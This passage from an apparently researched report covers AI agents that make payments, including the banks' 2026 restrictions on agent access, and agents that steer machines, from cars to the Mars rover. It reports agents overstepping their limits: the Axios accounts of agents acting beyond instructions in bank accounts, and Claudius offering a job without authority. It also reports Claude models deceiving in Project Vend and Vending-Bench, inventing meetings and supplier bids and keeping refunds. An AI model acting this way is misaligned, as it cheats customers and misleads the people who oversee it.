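AP2 can't reverse a payment. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts provide evidence of what each party saw and approved. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, strengthens this evidence by putting the merchant's signed terms inside the checkout mandate, so neither side can later substitute a different price. The specification leaves the dispute procedure to others.

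### Other standards and how widely they are used

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol covers the same kind of purchase with fewer signed documents. The agent sends the shop the order and a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount. This is simpler for the shop but provides less evidence of the user's original instructions. Visa's and Mastercard's own schemes focus on identifying approved agents and giving them tokens in place of ordinary card numbers.

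These systems overlap, and their owners are trying to connect them. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that people from Visa and Mastercard chair the alliance's payments group, and someone from OpenAI helps chair its group on agent authentication. Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, to make their agent protocols compatible, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

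It is hard to say how many agents pay through each system. AP2 was still a pre-release version when Google donated it, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Its published samples show that it can work, but they don't show that many shops use it. The OpenAI and Stripe protocol has supported one-click purchases from Facebook advertisements since March 2026, at merchants including Fanatics and Quince, according to MPost's *Meta Partners With Stripe To Enable One-Click In-App Checkout*. But a person clicks "Buy now" in that system, so these purchases provide little evidence of how much agents buy. Comparable figures for the card networks' schemes are hard to find.

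Stripe reported on 29 September that agent purchases through its Link wallet had multiplied by 38 in a month, but gave neither the number of purchases nor their value. Muse had launched that month, so the starting number may have been tiny. Link's claimed total of more than 300 million users doesn't show how many purchases agents make, since people can use the wallet without an agent. Still, Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe has taken a leading position in how agents pay.

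### Spending from a cryptocurrency wallet

A cryptocurrency wallet contains a private key, and anyone who can sign with that key can spend the money. The agent chooses a recipient and an amount, and the wallet software signs the transfer. A network of computers then checks the signature and the balance and adds the transfer to a shared ledger, without needing a bank's approval.

In one of AP2's code samples, an agent pays this way while its owner is absent, using a protocol called x402. A web service responds to the agent's request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the service delivers the data or computing time. This could suit payments of a few cents between programs, where a card fee might exceed the price.

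The ledger shows addresses and amounts, but not whether a person or a program decided to pay. The most an owner can lose is the wallet's balance, or less if the wallet software enforces a lower limit. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender generally can't undo it. The recipient may agree to a refund, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but the owner shouldn't rely on either. An owner willing to risk only $50 should therefore put no more than $50 in the wallet.

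### The largest possible loss

| Route | Who can tell that an agent is acting? | What caps the direct loss? | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's password | The bank, sometimes | Balance, available credit and transfer limits | Depends on the payment; often not for wires |
| Read-only open banking | The bank sees the data service, perhaps not the agent | No payment is possible | Nothing to reverse, but the agent keeps data it has read |
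| Single-use card | The wallet provider; often not the shop | Approved amount | Through a card dispute or a return |
| Signed mandate | Parties that check the mandate | User's signed limit, if nobody can reuse the mandate | Depends on the card or other payment method |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Usually nobody outside the agent's own system | Wallet balance or a programmed limit | Generally not without the recipient's help |

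If an agent malfunctions completely or a thief takes control of it, the owner can lose $50 if the agent has a single-use card with that limit, or $20,000 plus any overdraft if it has the password to an account holding that much. A daily transfer limit of $5,000 would spread the loss of that balance over four days and might give the owner time to notice.

If the chance of such a failure were one in a thousand each month, the average monthly loss would be five cents with the card and $20 with the password. Password access would have to fail 400 times less often for the two averages to match. But the $50 limit applies to each card, so an owner who approves ten cards without looking closely can lose $500.

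### The October 2026 bank restrictions

Muse's launch in September made password access an urgent issue for US banks. By late October several had announced restrictions, which the National Law Review and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describe bank by bank. The restrictions mainly affect agents that log in or move money inside an account, and don't stop a customer from linking a bank's card to a wallet such as Link.

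| Firm | What the firm said publicly | What rests on press reports | Access that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not act inside accounts; third parties may not log in with customers' credentials | – | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorized agents, including Muse | – | Read-only connections for agents in development |
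| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in to accounts or transact on its digital platforms | – | Limited read-only data through approved services |
| Bank of America | It is working with AI providers so that a human authorizes money leaving an account | It restricts agents' access to accounts, according to the Financial Times and Axios | Read-only data through authorized services |
| Morgan Stanley | It has not observed rogue agents on its platforms | It has begun blocking outside agents, according to Axios and Reuters | Not reported |

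JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, explained the bank's policy on a 13 October earnings call, saying that outside agents were too risky for clients and for the bank. Schwab has a similar policy, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the number of blocked attempts was in the "tens and twenties" each week. He also said that few people were using agents this way and that Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. Schwab plans to offer connections through MCP, with permission to read balances and do research but not to move money.

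Bank of America's position is less absolute. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, talked on 14 October about keeping a human in charge of outgoing payments, which would still allow an agent to prepare a payment. PYMNTS reports that the bank is also writing liability rules with agent developers. Wells Fargo changed its contract terms rather than impose an outright block.

On 22 October Axios went further than the banks' own statements, reporting that banks had detected agents that appeared to go beyond their instructions in customer accounts, and that some agents had contacted call centers. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She added that in many cases customers had given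 an agent their login. Reuters' two unnamed sources confirmed that major banks were blocking agents, but the claim about agents exceeding their instructions came from Axios.

None of these reports established that a customer lost money, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that they don't show widespread unauthorized transfers. Axios didn't say how many accounts were affected. An unwanted phone call is evidence that an agent misjudged its task, but only weak evidence that agents are taking customers' savings.

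Coverage through about 1 December reports no reversal of the October restrictions. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens changed their terms in November to make customers responsible for outside agents' actions. Google and Anthropic introduced read-only tools for analyzing spending. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that Singapore's three local banks were also blocking outside agents, while the country's financial regulator planned a "Know Your Agent" protocol for secure transactions.

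### Security, deposits and the freedom to delegate

The banks' security argument is strongest against password sharing. Banks ask for a second proof of identity so that a stolen password alone won't be enough, and a customer who passes the one-time code to software weakens that protection. A criminal's program can pretend to be a customer's agent, and a genuine agent can exceed its instructions or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in text. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to the National Law Review. The bank would still need to know what the customer had authorized.

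Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. They earn much of their income by paying little or nothing on deposits and lending the money at higher rates. On 27 September, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, described a scenario in which every household uses an agent to move its cash from checking accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%.

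The National Law Review cites an estimate that such movement could cost banks $47 billion a year. Dagens PS's *Storbankernas rädsla* traces the figure to the Financial Times, which found about $1.6 trillion sitting in interest-free accounts at three banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. If the three had to pay 3% on all of it, the cost would be

$$\$1.6\text{ trillion} \times 0.03 \approx \$48\text{ billion a year},$$

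which matches the published $47 billion after rounding. iProUP's *Agentes de IA amenazan depósitos bancarios y ponen en riesgou$s500.000 millones* instead applies the figure to the core deposits of all US banks. That can't be right, because 3% of those roughly $16 trillion would be about $480 billion.

The $47 billion at stake is almost half of the three banks' combined profits, according to iProfesional's *Agentes de IA que asisten a ahorristas podrían costarle a los bancos*, which describes a loss on that scale as doubtful. Many customers keep money in checking accounts for automatic bills or emergencies, and may not trust a technology company to move it. But the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that banks' profits from deposits could fall by 20% or more if just 5% to 10% of checking balances moved to better-paying alternatives.

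JPMorgan is building a tool, Smart Cash, to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products, so it evidently doesn't object to all automatic transfers. The bank can supervise its own software more closely than it can supervise Muse, so building its own tool is consistent with the security argument, but the tool also keeps customers' money at JPMorgan. The public also has an interest in slower withdrawals, because thousands of agents reacting to the same bad news could worsen a bank run.

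Customers have a reasonable claim to delegate tedious work, since they may lack the time to compare savings rates every week or argue over a fee. The dispute predates today's agents. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* described a startup called Cushion, whose software logged in to customers' accounts and disputed charges, winning almost $1 million in refunds in just over a year. One large bank urged Cushion to use an approved data service instead, but the founder worried that this would prevent the software from contesting the bank's fees.

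After the Axios report, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that using an agent with a customer's permission may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack, and that banks should support such agents. In a longer version of his statement in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he pointed to American Express, whose authorized connection in Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. But he called read-only access a sensible interim step and said full access with a customer's password was in a different risk category.

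So the banks and this prominent defender of agents are closer than you would think from the headlines. Banks have good security reasons to refuse shared passwords, but those reasons don't justify permanently refusing to offer any restricted way to pay. A bank could let a customer authorize an agent to pay one electricity company up to $200 a month, with a separate key and a record of each payment. That would address much of the security concern, though the bank would still have to settle who pays for mistakes. Automatic transfers to a savings account at a rival could work under similar limits, but banks have the strongest commercial reason to delay those.

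## How does an agent act on vehicles, robots and industrial equipment?

A vehicle or machine keeps moving after it receives a command and may need a hundred small corrections every second, whereas a bank transfer is a single message that needs no further control once the bank accepts it. Language models are usually too slow to make these corrections, so engineers leave them to faster software and use the model to set the machine's goals.

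### Slow decisions and fast control

The usual design has three layers. The language model sets a goal or picks from a fixed list of skills, such as "go to" or "pick up". A conventional planner turns the goal or skill into a route, a series of movements or a setpoint (the value a machine should hold). A controller reads the sensors many times a second and adjusts the actuators to follow the plan.

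| Layer | In a freezer | In a car | Typical time for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Decides that the stock needs colder storage | Chooses the other cold store as the destination | Seconds |
| Planner | Sets −18 °C and a defrosting schedule | Finds a route, then a path along the lane | A fraction of a second to minutes |
| Controller | Switches the compressor and fans | Adjusts the steering, motor and brakes | Milliseconds |

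Suppose a model call takes 2 seconds. A PLC that repeats its program every 10 milliseconds completes

$$\frac{2\ \text{s}}{0.010\ \text{s}} = 200$$

cycles in that time. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h, covers 60 metres. If a child runs into the road 40 metres ahead, the car will have passed that point before the model finishes its answer.

The same delay hardly matters for the freezer's temperature. If the freezer warms by 1 °C in ten minutes, it warms by about 0.003 °C during the call. So a model can reasonably choose a setpoint, even though it can't operate the valves and motors that maintain it.

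A controller needs its answer before a fixed deadline in every cycle, so a model that is faster on average would help but wouldn't be enough. Engineers can work out the longest time a PLC's short program will take, but a call to a model in a distant data centre may occasionally take several seconds because the network is busy.

A model can avoid some of the delay by writing a program in advance. The machine then runs the program without waiting for the model, but it also carries out any mistakes in the program at its own speed.

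The control layers don't correct a bad goal. A freezer controller will hold +8 °C as steadily as −18 °C unless someone has limited the settings it accepts.

### Sending, unlocking and steering a car

An agent can send a car a destination in a single command, and a driver or self-driving software still decides when to brake and which lane to use. Unlocking a car also takes a single command, so the model's delay isn't a problem, but a mistake can let a thief in. Steering requires continuous control, with deadlines that a 2-second model call can't meet.

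Language-model assistants in current cars set destinations. According to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025), Tesla's December 2025 update let Grok, the assistant made by xAI, add, remove and reorder stops in response to ordinary speech. If the driver has switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, the car then drives to the address. Full Self-Driving does the steering, as it would if the driver had typed the address, so a language-model agent that chooses the destination for such software isn't operating the car.

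In spring 2026, Google began replacing its older assistant with Gemini in cars that have Google's built-in software. Kumari reports in *Cars with Google built-in get Gemini for natural interactions, car control* that drivers can ask Gemini for directions, message summaries and help with replies. If they say they feel cold, it can adjust the heating. It can also control the defroster and report an electric car's battery level. Google warns drivers not to rely on it for critical information or safety-related matters.

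Tesla's summer 2026 update gave Grok control of cabin equipment and some driving settings. MotorBox's *Grok diventa sempre più utile sulle Tesla* describes a demonstration by Sawyer Merritt, who writes about Tesla. In a single request, he asked Grok to fold the mirrors, run the wipers at their fastest setting, set the cabin to 65 °F, open the self-driving app and open the glovebox, and Grok did all five. A second request switched off the wipers and unfolded the mirrors, according to *Grok Илона Маска получил еще больше контроля над Tesla* (2026). Tesla's undated support page, *Grok*, describes an earlier version that could not issue commands to the vehicle.

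The published lists of Grok's new functions include the glovebox but not unlocking the doors. Tesla's *Voice Commands*, which covers the company's older voice system, lists a command to lock them. Phone apps already unlock many cars, so an agent with the same permission could probably do it too, but that isn't evidence that Grok or Gemini does.

Tesla has also been working on letting Grok direct the driving itself. In July 2026 a Tesla owner asked for a way to tell the car which driveway to enter, and Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI work, replied "Working on it", according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026). Elon Musk had predicted in June that the feature would arrive in about three months, but Tesla had announced no date. If the feature works as described, a driver could say "turn left at the stop sign" and Grok would interpret the request. This would give Grok more influence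 over the car than choosing a destination does, but the driving software would still carry out the turn.

### Two rover drives on Mars

The Perseverance rover on Mars shows all three layers, under unusually close supervision. A radio signal from Earth took about twenty minutes to reach the rover in December 2025, so nobody could steer it directly. Human planners normally study images of the ground and set waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. A mistake can end a mission. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

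For drives on 8 and 10 December, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this planning job to Anthropic's Claude, along with data and lessons from years of rover driving. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images and ground-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's special programming language.

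The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also made small changes to the route. Ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the human drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav system steered around obstacles without using a language model.

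Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. The second drive took two and a half hours, an average of less than 3 centimetres a second. At that speed, the rover would cover about 5 centimetres during a 2-second model call, compared with the car's 60 metres. Even so, it didn't need a model call during the drive, because the plan was already on board.

NASA JPL writes that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. That claim seems a little too strong, given the experience the engineers supplied and the change they made. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve planning time, but neither organization reports a measured comparison. Two successful drives are good evidence that a model can draft a usable route for experts to check, but little evidence of how often its routes would fail without that check.

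### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic tested a less supervised arrangement in Project Fetch. It randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team completed more tasks and took about half as long. Claude couldn't do the job alone at that time because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

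In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated much of the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move from one task to the next. The model had to connect to the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), write a program to control the robot, track its path and detect the ball.

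| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The model's times varied little in absolute terms across three trials, but it failed to fetch the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball to knock the ball toward the starting point, but it couldn't control the push precisely enough. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice because they could see the ball drift and quickly adjust the next nudge. The human teams' autonomous fetching programs had also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked.

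This was a small test of Anthropic's own model, with one human team in each condition, but the large difference in time is hard to dismiss. It concerns finding out how to connect to a machine and writing the first working program, tasks whose difficulty once protected machines from inexperienced users. The experiment didn't test low-level control, such as how the robot's motors should move its legs, which the robot's existing software already handled. The difference in speed also doesn't show that the work was safe. In the first phase, a runaway robot almost rammed one of the human teams.

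### Laboratories and homes

In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses an experiment, instruments carry it out, and the results help the software choose the next one. Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 for much of this work. The model searched the web and the instruments' manuals, calculated quantities and wrote code for a robot that measures out liquids. When it used the wrong command name for a heating device, it checked the manual and corrected its code.

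The team asked Coscientist to carry out two well-known types of reaction that join carbon atoms, and chemical analysis showed that it had made the intended products. People still moved the sample plates between instruments, so the process wasn't fully automatic. The liquid-handling robot's own software drove its motors, just as AutoNav handled the rover's steering between waypoints.

Home automation uses a simpler version of the same design. Home Assistant, a free program that connects household devices, has let users link it to a language model since June 2024. The user chooses which devices the model can reach and then asks, for example, for a warmer bedroom. The model picks a predefined command and a temperature, and the thermostat controls the heating. Users do their main part earlier than in Project Fetch, when they choose the devices, and don't normally approve each command. This leaves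 the assistant open to hijacking by hidden instructions, one of the attacks that connecting systems makes possible.

### The levels of an industrial network

Many factories and utilities arrange their networks according to the Purdue Model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The model divides a network into levels, with the physical equipment at the bottom and office computers at the top. Security teams use the boundaries between levels to stop a problem in the office from reaching the machines.

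The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre led joint guidance on AI in such networks, with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), sets out where companies use or could use different kinds of AI. The cold-store examples in this table were added for this report.

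| Purdue level | What it contains | At the cold store | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, compressor motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar equipment | Freezer controller | Small predictive models that detect abnormal readings or help keep a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control software for one process | Display for one freezer room | Predictive models that warn of faults |
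| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and production management | Temperature history of every freezer | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Email, accounts, van dispatch | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes |

CISA and its partners say companies typically use language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the plant. This description doesn't forbid using them at lower levels. The wholesaler's agent belongs mostly at the upper levels, where it can reach email, payments and dispatch, but its query to the building controller crosses into the equipment network.

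### Advice to plant operators

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. Many large cold stores use ammonia, which is toxic, as a refrigerant, so deciding whether to shut down the cooling plant after a leak alarm is a safety decision. An error in comparing repair firms, which isn't a safety decision, will probably waste only time or money.

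CISA and its partners also recommend having the plant send data out, so that the AI system doesn't need lasting access to the plant's internal network. The freezer controller could send temperature readings every minute over a one-way connection to a database on the business side. The agent would read the database and never contact the controller. Someone who took over the agent could still misuse its email or payment account, but couldn't use this connection to switch off a compressor.

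The drawback of this arrangement is that the agent can't restart the compressor either. If the agent needs to influence the equipment, the agencies advise limiting its active control unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They suggest using safety thresholds and readings from separate sensors to decide when a person should step in. At the cold store, the agent might recommend a restart, and a technician would compare the reported −9 °C with a second thermometer before agreeing.

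Human approval provides little protection if the person giving it has forgotten how the plant works. The agencies therefore want staff to keep their manual skills and to know what to do when the AI's output is wrong. The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. For example, the freezer's thermostat could hold the last approved temperature whenever the agent stops responding or its output falls outside set limits.

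The guidance is voluntary, and its worked example of predictive maintenance on a generator is fictional. It includes no experiment comparing plants that follow the advice with plants that don't. The evidence for it comes mostly from long experience with separating industrial networks and from the known errors of language models. That evidence is enough to justify caution about safety decisions, but not to determine how long human approval should be allowed to delay action in a fast-moving emergency.

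### An agent that reboots industrial equipment

Waiting for a person to respond during a cyberattack could be harmful. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent trained at KTH, a university in Stockholm, to decide without human approval when to reset parts of an industrial network. The agent is a small neural network, not a language model, and it learned through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to the penalties or rewards that follow.

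Le and Stadler tested it on a network they built from software containers on a computer, not on a live plant. The network had three supervisory machines, two PLCs and two simulated water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network, looks for supervisory machines, breaks into one, studies how it controls the PLCs and then tampers with a tank.

Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets crossing the network. It can't see the attacker, so it keeps 500 guesses about the state of every machine. It moves each guess forward using a model of how the network and the attacker behave, then favours the guesses that best fit the new counts. It uses these to estimate, for example, the probability that the attacker has corrupted a tank's process.

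The agent then takes one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory machines, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment, changes its network address and replaces its login credentials, which removes the attacker's access but may interrupt production. The agent learned to keep the total of this cost low:

$$C_t = \sum_h \sigma_h(S_t^h) + \sum_p \sigma_p(S_t^p) + \sigma_d(D_t)$$

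The first term adds a penalty for each supervisory machine $h$, which rises from 0 for an untouched machine to 3.5 for one the attacker is ready to use against a tank. The second adds 10 for each corrupted tank process $p$ in every 30-second period. The last penalizes the agent's own action $D_t$, adding 2 for each machine and 3 for each tank process it resets.

Suppose the agent estimates a probability $q$ that a tank process is corrupt. Leaving it alone carries an expected penalty of $10q$ in this period, while resetting it carries a penalty of 3. A rule based only on the present period would reset the tank when $10q > 3$, or when $q$ is above 30%. Under this rule, a plant could lose production to a reset even though an attack on that tank was less likely than not. The trained agent also considers later periods, so its decisions can differ from this rule.

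Against each of three attack strategies, the agent's costs were close to those of a comparison agent that could see the full state of the network. Training took about an hour on a laptop-class processor. The result is promising for a research prototype, but the test had weaknesses that matter in a real plant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent's guesses depend on a description of the attacker it is fighting. Le and Stadler didn't study other networks or types of attack.

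They also left operational safety to future work. Their formula gives every tank reset a penalty of 3, whatever the tank is doing. A real operator would care whether the tank was idle or adding a chemical, since a reset at the wrong moment could cause the harm the agent is meant to prevent.

The KTH agent departs from the advice of CISA and its partners by acting on control equipment with no person in the loop. In its favour, it has only seven possible actions, and engineers can test each before installation. A language model with a general command line could do far more, including things nobody thought to test. But the short list isn't enough protection, because one of the actions resets the whole plant. Le and Stadler plan to try their method on an industrial testbed with safety limits, which would be a much better test of whether it is suitable for real machinery.

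### Machines and money under one process

Most of the machine-controlling systems described so far cannot pay for anything. The clearest exception in a vehicle is Grok, the assistant in Tesla cars. *טסלה משלבת את Grok ברכב*, from the Israeli news site Srugim, describes a test version that connects the assistant to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. A driver can ask it to arrange a meeting, find an email, order coffee to collect on the way or complete an online purchase. It shows or reads out the details, including the price, before the driver confirms an order. These functions appear in the same interface as navigation, music and air conditioning.

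At launch, the more advanced functions required a $300-a-month subscription, so probably few drivers had them. The description also comes from one secondary report, which doesn't make clear whether a single process keeps the records for both the purchases and the car or the interface passes requests to separate programs. The driver seems to start each job by speaking, so Grok may also fail the test of running unprompted.

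There is better evidence that Meta's Muse is persistent: it runs in the background and makes purchases. It also connects to smart-home apps, but it's unclear from the coverage which household devices it can control and which it can only read data from.

| System | Physical surface | Way to spend money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in Tesla cars | Destination, climate, mirrors, wipers, glovebox | Online purchases after confirmation | In use as a test version, according to Srugim |
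| Muse | Smart-home apps; extent of control unclear | Purchases through Link | In use |
| Gemini in cars | Destination, heating, defrosting | None reported | In use |
| Claude planning for Perseverance | Rover's route, after human checks | None | Two drives |
| Opus 4.7 in Project Fetch | Robot dog | None | Experiment |
| Coscientist | Laboratory robot | None | Experiment |
| KTH reset agent | Simulated PLCs and tanks | None | Experiment without a language model |

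Gemini may come closer to Grok. Kumari reports that Google plans to add Gmail and Calendar in cars with its built-in software. In October 2026, Google brought Gemini's Personal Intelligence, which uses information from a person's Google apps, to Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a car's screen. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* that cars with the built-in software will get it in the coming months. With access to a calendar, the assistant could suggest a destination without being told the address, but it couldn't use that access to pay for anything.

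So the systems found in use combine shopping only with a car's navigation and cabin controls, and possibly with household devices. None of them joins a payment account to a car's steering or to a factory controller, or matches the cold-store agent's mix of industrial equipment, payments and van dispatch. A technically skilled owner could assemble something similar with OpenClaw without telling anyone, so a survey of announced products can't show how many private versions exist.

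## How reliably does one agent carry out tasks across surfaces?

A job that crosses several surfaces usually has more steps than a job on one, and each step is another chance to fail. The cold-store agent's log has eight entries, but the night's work may involve twenty or thirty actions, because booking a repair through a website can take a dozen clicks.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job. A job of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

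$$P = p^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes about 82% of 20-step jobs and 61% of 50-step jobs. It would need to be about 99.8% reliable per step to complete 90% of 50-step jobs.

The formula underestimates the success rate when the agent can repair its errors. If a click opens the wrong page, the next screenshot will usually show this and the agent can go back. If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs four out of five of these errors, only 0.2% of steps cause lasting failures, and the agent completes about 90% of 50-step jobs.

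Errors also cluster in particular jobs. An agent that misunderstood 2% of its jobs, got half the steps wrong in each of those and made no other mistakes would get 99% of its steps and 98% of its jobs right. The other 2% of jobs may be as hard to catch as the repair visit saved under the wrong week.

Some errors, such as a wire transfer to the wrong company, may be impossible to fix. An average success rate doesn't show how many failures are of this kind, so trials in which an agent handles real money and goods are a useful supplement to it.

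### Project Vend, 2025

The best-documented trial of this kind dates from 2025 and used models that are now several generations old, so its results don't measure how reliable current models are. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout.

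The agent, nicknamed Claudius, searched the web for products, took requests from real customers on Slack, set prices and kept notes on its stock and cash. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves with real goods for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

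The shop lost money. Its net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end the codes, then brought them back within days.

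Claudius also made false statements. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with an invented Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

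Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the project's second phase, describes several months in which Claude Sonnet 4.0, and then 4.5, ran a business. The agent gained a customer database, a web browser, reminders, links for collecting payment in advance, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It still needed a person to pay for purchases. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

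Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, seems to have helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one published message, it misstated the gap to its own sales target by about $64. The second agent was a poor check on Claudius because the two ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

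The remaining errors mostly concerned law, authority and gullibility. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius had no authority to hire, but offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also mishandled a staff vote to name the chief-executive agent. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir had won the job.

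The newer models' share of the progress is hard to tell because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping stages, and customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. Newsroom staff at the Wall Street Journal, who set out to find weaknesses, did not tire in this way. Futurism reports that the agents there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

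### Newer models in a simulated business

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the final balance averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

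Scores have risen quickly. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By August Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That average is only loosely comparable with the earlier scores because it comes from a test in which three models ran competing machines. It is about 18% of the estimated human result, but that estimate wasn't calculated for the competition.

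The models' conduct didn't improve along with their scores. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces with competitors and ignored refunds. The simulation's instruction to do whatever it takes to maximize the balance may partly explain this conduct, though a shop owner who gave the same instruction probably wouldn't expect fraud.

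Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model earned less than its predecessors. Andon Labs found none of their deceptive behaviour in it, though it still took part in some price-fixing. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a return in Claude Fable 5 toward the earlier pattern of higher earnings and deceptive behaviour. A newer model can therefore earn more than the one before it and also behave less honestly.

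### A real shop and a real café

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave agents control of two ordinary businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, while people do the physical work. These systems are probably the closest documented equivalent of the cold-store agent, because each one hires, orders, pays and schedules in pursuit of one business goal.

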